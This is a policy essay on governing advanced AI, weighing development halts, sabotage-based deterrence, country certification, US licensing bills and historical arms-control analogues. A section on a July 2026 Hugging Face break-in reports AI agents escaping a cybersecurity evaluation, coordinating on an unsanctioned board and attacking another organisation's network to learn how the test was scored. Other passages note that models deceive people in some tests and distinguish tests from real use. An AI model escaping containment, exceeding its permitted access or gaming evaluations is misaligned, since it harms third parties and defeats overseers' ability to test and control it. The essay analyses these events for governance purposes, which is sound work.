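A halt would give up the benefits that more capable general models could bring to medicine, science and the economy. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, and that officials could approve larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving cars and other safe uses. This would preserve many benefits, but not those that require better general models. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal would give up much less, since ordinary development could continue until a rival considered it dangerous. But they don't say exactly where that point lies, and a company could invest billions before finding out.

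Critics also fear that a halt would help authoritarian governments by giving officials power to track researchers and inspect private computing. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, a successful superintelligence project could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but the agreement would still carry its own danger. The United States and China would hold vetoes over everyone else's AI, and a permanent division of that kind can cause great resentment, as it has under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MAIM leaves power with the states best able to sabotage others, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that it would concentrate enough power for a small group to take over using AI.

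### Escalation

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* adds that leaders must already share certain beliefs about the danger. A government that thought its project harmless would treat an attack on its data centre as an act of war. MIRI's draft agreement reduces this problem among its members by setting a numerical limit and requiring any attacker to explain itself publicly, but countries outside the agreement would have accepted neither rule.

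Hendrycks and colleagues hope that secret cyberattacks would make bombing unnecessary. They see it as an advantage that the victim may not realise anyone interfered, since training runs often go wrong anyway. But an attack cannot deter a government that mistakes it for a software fault. A government might also retaliate after wrongly blaming a real fault on sabotage.

The usual reply is that an unrestrained race could also lead to war, and *Against racing to AGI* accepts this. Which risk is greater depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is near, threatening sabotage may be less dangerous than letting one country build it first. If it is decades away, governments would be risking war to stop projects that would have failed anyway.

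### Whether a halt could end

MIRI's conditions for ending the halt may be hard to meet during it. Without building anything close to a superintelligence, researchers would have to show that their methods could control one. They could study existing models, which already deceive people in some tests, and officials could authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations. But success with weaker systems might not convince experts who expect new problems to appear only in stronger ones. If companies instead try to learn from more powerful systems, as those hoping to automate safety research propose, they may build a dangerous system before they know how to control it.

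The decision to resume would also be political. The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could keep the halt in place if it feared the other would gain more from ending it. Either might also leave the agreement if it suspected the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, even if it proved too short to solve the problem.

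Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more gradual way out of the standoff through prosperity, better relations and joint development. This would require rivals to trust one another's inspections and agree on how much risk to accept. MIRI's treaty requires much the same at the beginning. A long standoff could make this harder. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence will probably be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving, and that several years of it may make advanced AI more likely to have the wrong goals.

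## Proposals to license, inspect and certify advanced AI

Governments could also let companies keep building advanced AI as long as they meet safety standards and accept outside checks. Under a 2023 plan, an international body would certify countries, and trade with those that fail would be restricted. In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three proposals to regulate AI companies directly by early December 2026. None of the three is law, and no government has set up the international body.

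### An organisation that certifies countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would harmonise minimum standards for regulating advanced AI. Each country would write the standards into its own law and supervise its own companies. The IAIO would then check whether each country's rules and regulator were good enough, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators, and certify the country as a whole.

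The plan would keep international inspectors out of most AI companies. Trager and colleagues think countries with leading developers would otherwise worry about losing their secrets, and they expect a domestic regulator to respond faster to violations. The plan covers only civilian AI, because they think progress on regulating military systems would be slower. A government could therefore build a dangerous system under military authority without breaking the plan's rules, a gap that also exists in civil aviation's rules.

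Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to comply. Certified countries would ban AI-dependent imports from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Countries usually prefer to leave sanctions to others, because enforcing them means losing business. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, after some notice. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one could then lose its own certificate.

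One of their models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. In 2021 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP when the task force put it on its "grey list".

### What happens to an uncertified country

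Suppose a country has no AI regulator when the IAIO opens. A company there has trained a general-purpose model on imported chips and sells access to businesses abroad. A local carmaker uses the model in its voice assistant.

When the notice period ends, businesses in certified countries have to stop using the model. The carmaker loses those markets too unless it changes its assistant, because the ban covers the whole supply chain. The AI company can keep the chips it has, but suppliers in certified countries won't sell it more.

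The government can end the restrictions by passing the required laws and setting up a regulator that satisfies the IAIO's auditors. If it has too few experts, it can ask the IAIO to monitor its companies on its behalf. Once certified, the country may also have to ban AI products from uncertified countries. The chip ban is selective denial, but the country can get it lifted by accepting the rules, as with the trade restrictions in the chemical weapons treaty.

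If the government refuses, the damage depends on who else has joined. If the United States, Europe and China had all joined, the company would have few large markets left. If China stayed out, the company could sell there and might eventually buy Chinese chips, although Huawei can't yet meet demand in China. Trager and colleagues would accept starting with a small group, which makes agreement easier but gives outsiders more places to trade.

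Enforcing the import ban would also be difficult. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a foreign model to design a car part, whereas a bank can usually see which country a payment came from. A company could run an uncertified country's open-weight model under another name. The ban would probably work best against online services and products that openly contain AI. Even then, an excluded country might challenge it under World Trade Organization rules, which limit discrimination between members but allow exceptions for safety and security.

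### Whether restraint is rational for rivals

No certification system would achieve much unless the United States and China took part. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, by the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, is the rational choice for each country.

Whether they are right depends on what a government thinks it would gain by racing. In an example with invented numbers, a country values mutual restraint at 4, winning a race against a rival that holds back at 5, an even race at 2, and falling behind at 0. If anyone loses control of AI, every country ends up at −15. The table gives the country's average result.

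| What the two countries do | No risk of losing control | 10 percent risk if anyone races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.3 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | −1.5 |

With no risk, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. With a 10 percent risk, the country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) think competition over AI resembles a stag hunt more than a race. In their view, part of the reward for cooperating is preventing dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat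 from the other.

In a stag hunt, each country has to judge how likely the other is to cooperate. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when:

*4p − 1.5(1 − p) > 3p + 0.3(1 − p)*

The country should hold back if it is more than about 64 percent sure that its rival will. But if it puts the risk of losing control below 5 percent, winning alone becomes more attractive than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

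Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore seems right for governments that take the risk of losing control seriously and can check on each other. Root (2026), however, begins *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In general, repeated rounds can make cooperation rational because each side can punish cheating later, but that helps less if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others for good.

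### Constraints that a rival could check

Inspections matter in a stag hunt because they can make each side more confident that the other is holding back. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

An article in War on the Rocks describes a joint secretariat that would receive authenticated records of how each of two countries used its chips and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat could ask for managed access to the site. The countries would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. The article warns that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

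Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The terms would still have to suit both sides. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. This would use denial to reach governance. It might work, but China could respond by relying even less on American technology, as it did when the United States offered it H200 chips.

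Some analysts oppose such proposals altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that countries are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly increase their power. A government that gives this potential gain more weight than the risk of losing control of AI is back in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Three American proposals

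The American government already approves some AI releases informally. In 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI agreed, and that the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. No statute set out the test the model had to pass.

The three proposals in Congress would give such decisions a legal basis. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes Rasser's proposal for a permanent agency to review the security risks of AI models.

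| Proposal | Who tests | How the government could stop a model | Other features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | By blocking a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | By withholding the approval that every advanced model would need before release | A full licensing system |
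| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking release, or through an emergency order | Government safety standards, civil penalties, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Rasser's agency | A new review agency | Through new emergency powers | Remedies in proportion to the problem |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. Under the July version, large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of model weights, and decisions about releasing a model or using it internally, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Licensed private organisations would check the developers' work. Violators could face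 fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and companies could get a hearing and go to court over emergency orders.

Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an earlier draft allowed 15 days, and that three of the four conditions for a reportable incident don't require harm. Officials could therefore learn about near misses, much as aviation regulators do.

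The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest of these proposals and is the only one with sponsors from both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, set some of the requirements. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill's emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

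Rasser designed the agency in response to the order that took Fable 5 offline in June. It would apply one process to every major developer and have its own legal authority, so officials would no longer have to stretch export law to cover AI. It would also work towards mutual recognition of reviews with allied countries. In June, proportionate remedies could have let other customers keep working while the government, for example, required a stronger filter within a few days or limited hacking requests to verified users.

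### Denial inside a governance system

All of these proposals rely on denial at some point. Under the MONITOR Act, denial would be the default, and nobody could release an advanced model until the government approved it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could normally proceed unless officials intervened. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version would let the commerce secretary suspend the development as well as the deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

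The SAFE AI Act could come close to a partial halt. It would let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues conclude would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Unlike MIRI's treaty, which would limit training and research for everyone at fixed levels, CAISI could adjust its limits as evidence came in, but only for companies under American law.

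Because nobody can recall released weights, a licensing system would need to be stricter at the start for open-weight models than for models that run only on the developer's computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) describes models escaping their testing environment and compromising another organisation's network without being instructed to.

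METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. METR reached these findings within weeks. Hugging Face could have found traces of the intrusion in its own systems, but those would not have shown how or why the agents had organised themselves.

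An investigation like this depends on the company's cooperation, because the company holds most of the records. METR's later review of Anthropic's risk report also drew on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version. METR has no legal power to demand documents, question employees under oath or order changes. The American agency that investigates air crashes can issue subpoenas, so an airline cannot decide what investigators see. METR's work shows that outsiders can do the technical part of the job, but a law would have to give them access and protect employees who talk to them.

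Licensing releases would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during a test. The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use, but its evaluators would themselves have to run dangerous models to test them. Rules on how securely companies isolate models during testing would address the problem more directly. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August to add such rules to the FRONTIER Act.

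### Immature tests

Regulators may not have tests good enough to support a licence. In a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how their test worked.

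Supporters can reply that an imperfect test is still useful when a model fails it. If a model helps a novice make a weapon in a test, officials have good reason to stop its release, but they learn much less if it refuses. This favours letting officials block a model after bad results over a licence that treats good results as proof of safety. Limits on computing power or the pace of development depend less on tests, although officials still need some basis for choosing them.

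### Who watches the evaluators

Regulators and auditors may come to serve the companies they oversee. Private verifiers have a commercial reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them, and government evaluators who work inside a company may hope for a job there. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations urged the Senate to require independent audits and to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards.

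The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent. Rasser responds to the objection by arguing that the present system is already open to capture, because in June one company's unvalidated claim led the government to shut down another's models. That is a good argument for an agency with safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether government or private testers would be harder to capture. Government testers seem the better choice for decisions to block a model, since the public can hold them to account more easily, but the government would have to pay enough to attract people who could work at the companies instead.

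### Slow rules and fast models

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of about five in those 18 months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write its main rules. That is quick for an American regulator, but companies could still release new models in that time.

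The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act are a partial answer because they would begin almost immediately. But until the standards were ready, officials using those powers would have little guidance on what counts as too dangerous, much as in June. The White House can move faster without Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The next president could drop that requirement just as quickly.

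### Models from outside the system

American licences would do little about foreign developers that release their weights online. Strict rules might even send customers to those developers. In their letter, the senators similarly complain that the government's ad hoc approach gives businesses more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

A predictable law would address part of that complaint, since businesses could plan for it. The United States could also require foreign companies to meet its standards before selling AI services in the country, much as the IAIO plan would at the border. Neither step would stop someone from downloading a model, so the system would still need an agreement with China if Chinese open-weight models became dangerous enough.

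### No agreed standard of safety

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries only after governments agree on the risks and on minimum standards, but they do not supply those standards. The FRONTIER Act avoids having to define binding federal standards by not setting any. Aviation regulators have a numerical limit for catastrophic failures, but there is no accepted equivalent for an AI system that might escape control or help someone make a weapon.

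Regulators could begin with procedures, because governments that disagree about acceptable risk might still agree that companies must protect their model weights, report incidents and allow outside testing. Such an agreement would probably be enough to start an IAIO, whose auditors could check whether each country enforced those duties. It would be less useful to an official reviewing an application under the MONITOR Act. If a company had followed every procedure and its evaluators still disagreed about the danger, the official would have to decide how much risk to accept on the public's behalf.

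## What made denial or governance work, and where AI differs

Supporters of both models appeal to precedent, so it matters which features made the earlier regimes work and whether AI shares them. The table compares AI with the four older technologies. The entries are rough judgements, and several cover a wide range.

| Technology | Physical chokepoint | Telling civilian from military use | Spread through the economy | Capable actors | Harm from one failure | Verification |
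| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | Strong: enrichment and reprocessing | Hard, because the same plants serve both | Narrow: mainly electricity | Nine armed states, and about two dozen that have kept some capability | A destroyed city, or far worse in a war | Good for declared material, weak for secret sites |
| Biological | Weak: germs reproduce, and most occur in nature | Very hard | Wide | Many states and laboratories | From a few deaths to a pandemic | Very hard, and the treaty has no inspectors |
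| Chemical | Moderate: some key ingredients | Hard for ingredients, easier for tonnes of nerve agent | Wide | Most states with a chemical industry | Up to thousands of deaths | Fairly good at declared plants |
| Aviation | Moderate: few makers of large airliners | Usually easy | Wide | Few makers, but operators in nearly every country | Up to hundreds of deaths | Easy: aircraft are visible and have to land |
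| AI | Strong for advanced chips, none for released weights | Very hard | Very wide | Few leading developers, many users of open-weight models | Usually limited, possibly unrecoverable | Fair for large data centres, very hard for small ones and copied weights |

### The evidence for the AI row

AI's chokepoint is the manufacture of advanced chips, which depends on TSMC, ASML and only three makers of high-bandwidth memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The chokepoint seems real, given Huawei's small output, but it restricts training much more than the use of models that anyone can download.

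Civilian and military uses are very hard to tell apart because they can involve the same model. Fable 5's ability to find software flaws, for example, was as useful to defenders as to attackers.

The economic spread is already wide. In 2026 the businesses relying on advanced models or training their own ranged from legal technology to delivery.

Few companies can build the most capable models, but many people can run slightly older ones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) likewise rates the barriers to entry as high for leading developers and lower for anyone copying or running an existing model.

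The entry for harm is the least certain. The Hugging Face break-in in July was serious, but outsiders could still investigate and learn from it. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the case for expecting an unrecoverable one rests mainly on argument.

Verification depends heavily on the size of the site. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Governments could presumably do better, since Epoch AI was using public information and looking only for large sites.

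*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says inspectors could start visiting known data centres now, but inspections take many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, designed to catch a developer that is actively deceiving the auditors, are not yet feasible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that checks on how chips are used work only on chips that inspectors already monitor. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was breaking the rules.

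### How much states wanted the technology

A chokepoint made denial easier, but it did not determine whether a regime worked. Nuclear weapons had the strongest chokepoint and biological weapons had almost none, yet many governments went without both because they saw little need for them. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons and violated the ban on them. The chemical and aviation rules also gave members trade benefits and safer flying.

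These regimes therefore required fairly little of the states best able to refuse. The Baruch Plan and the 1932 proposals to internationalise aircraft would have required much more of them, and both failed.

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds it less favourable for coordination on most of them. Some of these dimensions concern motives that the table above leaves out. AI offers both economic and military advantages, so a government that stopped worrying about its rivals' armies would still want it for growth. AI also has no close substitute, and leading in it brings prestige, unlike using poison gas, which brings disgrace.

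Dasdan also considers timing. Armies used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, ten years before a treaty banned its use and 78 years before one banned the weapons completely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. Governments had seen what these weapons did before they agreed to control them, whereas they would have to control the most dangerous AI before seeing the harm it could do. Dasdan says the ratings are a personal qualitative assessment, and the prestige rating could change quickly after a serious accident.

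### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Even governments that want an agreement may be unable to verify compliance safely. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain this with two variables.

One variable is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It is high when the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, come from different production lines, operate in different places, and take a long time to convert from one to the other. The other variable is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated.

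Low distinguishability creates a detection problem. Suppose two rivals ban armed drones but allow commercial ones. If the factories look alike from outside, inspectors have to go inside and examine the designs. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because the same visit could reveal trade secrets, how the host builds its other drones, and where its industry is vulnerable to sabotage. Closer inspection is more likely to catch cheating, but it also reveals more about things the agreement doesn't cover.

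Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail when a technology has both problems, which they call the "dead zone". Their ratings for the technologies in the main table follow.

| Technology | Easy to tell apart? | Highly integrated? | What the theory predicts | What states agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | No | No | Close inspection, which states can tolerate | Intrusive inspections |
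| Biological (since 1953) | No | In civilian life only | Dead zone | A ban without inspections |
| Chemical | No | In civilian life only | Close inspection, which states can tolerate | Intrusive inspections |
| Military aircraft | Yes | Yes | Little inspection, with limits on access | Monitoring by national intelligence, or restricted inspections |
| AI | No | Yes | Dead zone | No agreed limits |

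Nuclear inspections were tolerable because nuclear plants are separate from most other things a state wants to hide. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about exposing the rest of their defences. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

Anti-satellite weapons had both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the late 1970s satellites supported a wide range of military and commercial activities. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might reveal enough information to create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

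Vaynman and Volpe expect the same outcome for AI. Signs of a system's military purpose would be hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Governments would refuse because their armed forces and industries use the same methods throughout. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess. A state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done, which is reasonable for many cyberattacks but useless against an irreversible loss of control over AI.

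### Whether AI is really in the dead zone

The theory fits the past well by its creators' own ratings. They examined 24 weapons technologies over 29 periods, including failed negotiations, and judged that 23 periods strongly supported it. But some of the ratings are open to question. They give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores but put them in different zones, so the two variables cannot by themselves explain why only the chemical ban has inspectors. They also rate military and civilian aircraft as easy to tell apart since 1903, although diplomats in 1932 feared that Germany could quickly turn its airliners into bombers.

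AI is also outside the cases they tested. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, partly because including them would have made the theory look stronger than it was. They describe AI as an enabling technology for many others, so their conclusion about it is an extrapolation. It is plausible, but the 29 periods support it less than they support the claims about missiles or warships.

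The prediction is most persuasive for a ban on military AI that leaves civilian AI alone. A ceiling on all large training runs would partly avoid the detection problem, because inspectors would only need to know how much computing a run had used, whatever its purpose. The disclosure problem would remain, since an inspector inside a data centre might learn about model weights and training methods.

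Newer verification methods could reduce what inspectors see. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and locating chips by signal delay as novel but not invasive. It suggests using export controls to test such methods before a wider AI agreement needs them. That seems sensible, because a failed test would do much less harm than a failed treaty. But a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is computing, and checking the computation will probably always reveal more to inspectors than checking the location.

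Distinguishability can also change. In 1964, talks on freezing ballistic missile numbers failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spaceflight. The United States wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to the rockets themselves, because American analysts were responding to visible differences in design and launch sites, not just to better satellites.

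Governments could deliberately make permitted AI systems distinct from restricted ones, although nobody separated the two kinds of rocket to make a treaty possible. In Hatz's review, Hickey draws a similar lesson from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and recommends making permitted and restricted systems technically easier to tell apart. For example, governments could require companies to do large training runs only at registered sites, so that a large run anywhere else would be suspicious whatever its purpose.

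### Denial was stronger but less durable

In their history of American policy, Gallagher and colleagues describe cooperative management as weaker but more durable than denial, which slowed but rarely stopped determined states. They conclude that any denial-based control will be "a stopgap solution at best".

The finding is useful, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Governments applied cooperative management mostly to nuclear, biological and chemical technology, and denial mostly to computers, machine tools and other goods with large commercial markets. Denial may have been less durable because those goods were harder to control. Export controls also supported the cooperative regimes, so their success was partly due to denial. A regime can also last a long time without working well, as the nuclear treaty's trouble with Iran shows.

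For new technologies, Gallagher and colleagues use seven considerations to judge whether a control is feasible and desirable:

- Is the technology mainly hardware or software? Suppliers can withhold a scarce part, but denial will probably fail if the technology is almost entirely software.
- How difficult is it to make? Expensive facilities and practical skills that take years to learn both slow imitators.
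- How far has it developed and spread? The more widely it has spread, the more parties have to take part in any control.
- How large is the civilian market? A large one lowers the cost of military purchases and gives companies more reason to resist controls.
- What would it disrupt? It might threaten nuclear deterrence, help weaker states, or make treaties easier to verify.
- Who has to cooperate, and how much power does each of them have?
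- How much further can the science take it, and do experts agree on the limits?

They applied these considerations to five technologies on a Commerce Department list. They judged that controls on computer vision, software that interprets images, were desirable but not feasible because the software had already spread too widely. Controls on quantum computing, quantum sensors and advanced navigation and timing systems seemed feasible for a while but not desirable, because the danger was too unclear to justify the lost benefits.

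Only hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, passed both tests, and only if the aim was to stop more countries from getting them. China and Russia already had advanced programmes, so denial could do little to slow them. Even keeping the weapons from other countries would need the United States, China and Russia to coordinate their exports, which was unlikely because their relations were poor.

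Gallagher and colleagues called these placements subjective. They took the viewpoint of an American official in 2023 and offered the chart as a way to debate where each technology belongs. They thought the most powerful governments and companies would consider denial of AI neither feasible nor desirable, and that cooperative management would be the most feasible approach if people agreed on rules for responsible use.

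By 2026, that placement has to be split between hardware and models. The American chip controls suggest that denying hardware is feasible for a time, while the small gap between American and Chinese models suggests that denying models is much harder, as one would expect from the question about hardware and software. At least one powerful government, the United States, has also changed its mind about whether denial is desirable, although its approval of H200 sales to China shows that its position remains unsettled.

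### Matching AI to past technologies

In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) handles the uncertainty about AI differently, by describing three forms AI might take and matching each to a technology that governments have tried to control before.

Parts of the nuclear model may suit AI if it could cause broad harm, takes great resources to build and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Those parts could include an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, provided governments agree on which risks they most need to prevent. If AI poses little danger, the Internet is a better model, and governments can leave most standards to technical communities in the private sector.

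The hardest case is AI that is cheap to develop but very dangerous. Vermeer warns against treating it as the American government once treated encryption. Export controls failed to stop encryption methods and programs from spreading, restrictions on publishing them were doubtful under free-speech law, and the effort set national security against the interests of American companies. Open-weight models could cause the same conflict.

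For this combination, Vermeer prefers the early history of genetic engineering. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. The pause held because the scientists were a fairly small group who broadly agreed on the risks. A later consensus against editing human embryos was weaker, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Vermeer notes that AI developers, including some who had signed it, promptly ignored a 2023 call for a pause.

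In 2026, training the most capable AI models resembles Vermeer's nuclear case, while released models are closer to encryption. The Asilomar approach looks less promising for either. Competing companies with billions of dollars at stake are unlikely to behave like a small scientific community, and someone who downloads a model to commit a crime has no reason to follow a professional norm.

### Lessons from five agreements

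Wasil and colleagues compare the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes with the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals and with the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They draw lessons about the need for verification and about how to design and run an agreement.

Powerful states usually want more say than others. Thirteen of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the rest are filled by elections that balance the regions. An AI agreement would probably have to give the United States and China special status too, but that status can make it hard to act against them. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus and has no way to expel a member, so Russia has been able to block updates to its control lists. Agreements between two countries avoid that sort of deadlock but depend on relations between the two. Russia stopped American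 inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

Members also need a reason to join and a way to keep up with the technology. The nuclear and chemical agencies help members with peaceful uses, and an AI agency could do the same by sharing safe applications. Wasil and colleagues think an AI agency would need strong technical staff, and that talented people may be more willing to join if it does constructive research as well as policing. Enforcement is the weakest part of the record, because the nuclear and chemical agencies rely largely on the UN Security Council, where Russia could protect Syria.

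These lessons are more useful for designing an agreement than for predicting whether one will work. Wasil and colleagues looked for an instance of suspected cheating or obstruction in every agreement and found one each time, so their cases cannot show how much inspection reduces cheating. Their account of Iran also shows the limits of inspection. An exiled opposition group, not the IAEA's inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, though inspections were still valuable afterwards in confirming that Iran had violated its obligations.

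### How much the comparison can prove

With only four past technologies to compare on six features, many explanations fit the record equally well. Chemical weapons differ from biological ones in having recognisable production plants, more obvious military value and an industry that wanted a treaty. Any of these differences could explain why only the chemical ban has inspectors, and more detail about the same two cases cannot show which explanation is right.

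People also remember some regimes better than others. Vermeer chose technologies because influential people had already proposed copying their governance. Wasil and colleagues studied only agreements that states had signed, which leaves out the anti-satellite talks and the plan to internationalise aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe handle this problem best because they include failures, but their list also has important gaps. One of their five examples of the dead zone is the motor vehicle, for which they record no attempt at an agreement, so it is weak evidence of whether one could have worked.

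Even in a well-chosen case, we can't observe what would have happened otherwise, a problem Hatz raises for nuclear history. In the same review, Zaidi and Dafoe add that the surviving historical record may be biased. Vermeer quotes the scholar Matthijs Maas: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

Advocates often choose an analogy after reaching their conclusion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses the nuclear and chemical treaties to support binding inspections, while AI Frontiers uses civil aviation to argue against denial. Each precedent has had successes, but citing it does not show that AI has the features that produced them. A better test is to name the feature thought to explain the success, then look for cases that had it and still failed. Syria, for example, hid chemical weapons for more than a decade even though the factories that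 make them are recognisable.

Dasdan finds AI unusually hard to control, as do Vaynman and Volpe, but Dasdan cites their article on dual use and verification. The two assessments are therefore not fully independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison is most trustworthy where it depends on a simple mechanism that still operates. For example, nobody can recall a copied file, and a state cannot use a chip it cannot buy or make. The comparison is much less trustworthy as a guide to how likely governments are to cooperate.

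### What should change a policymaker's mind

A strong chokepoint and easy verification help both denial and governance, so other features matter more in choosing between them. A government that controls chips can deny them to a rival or offer them as a reward for accepting inspections. A worldwide ban needs at least as much verification as a licensing system does.

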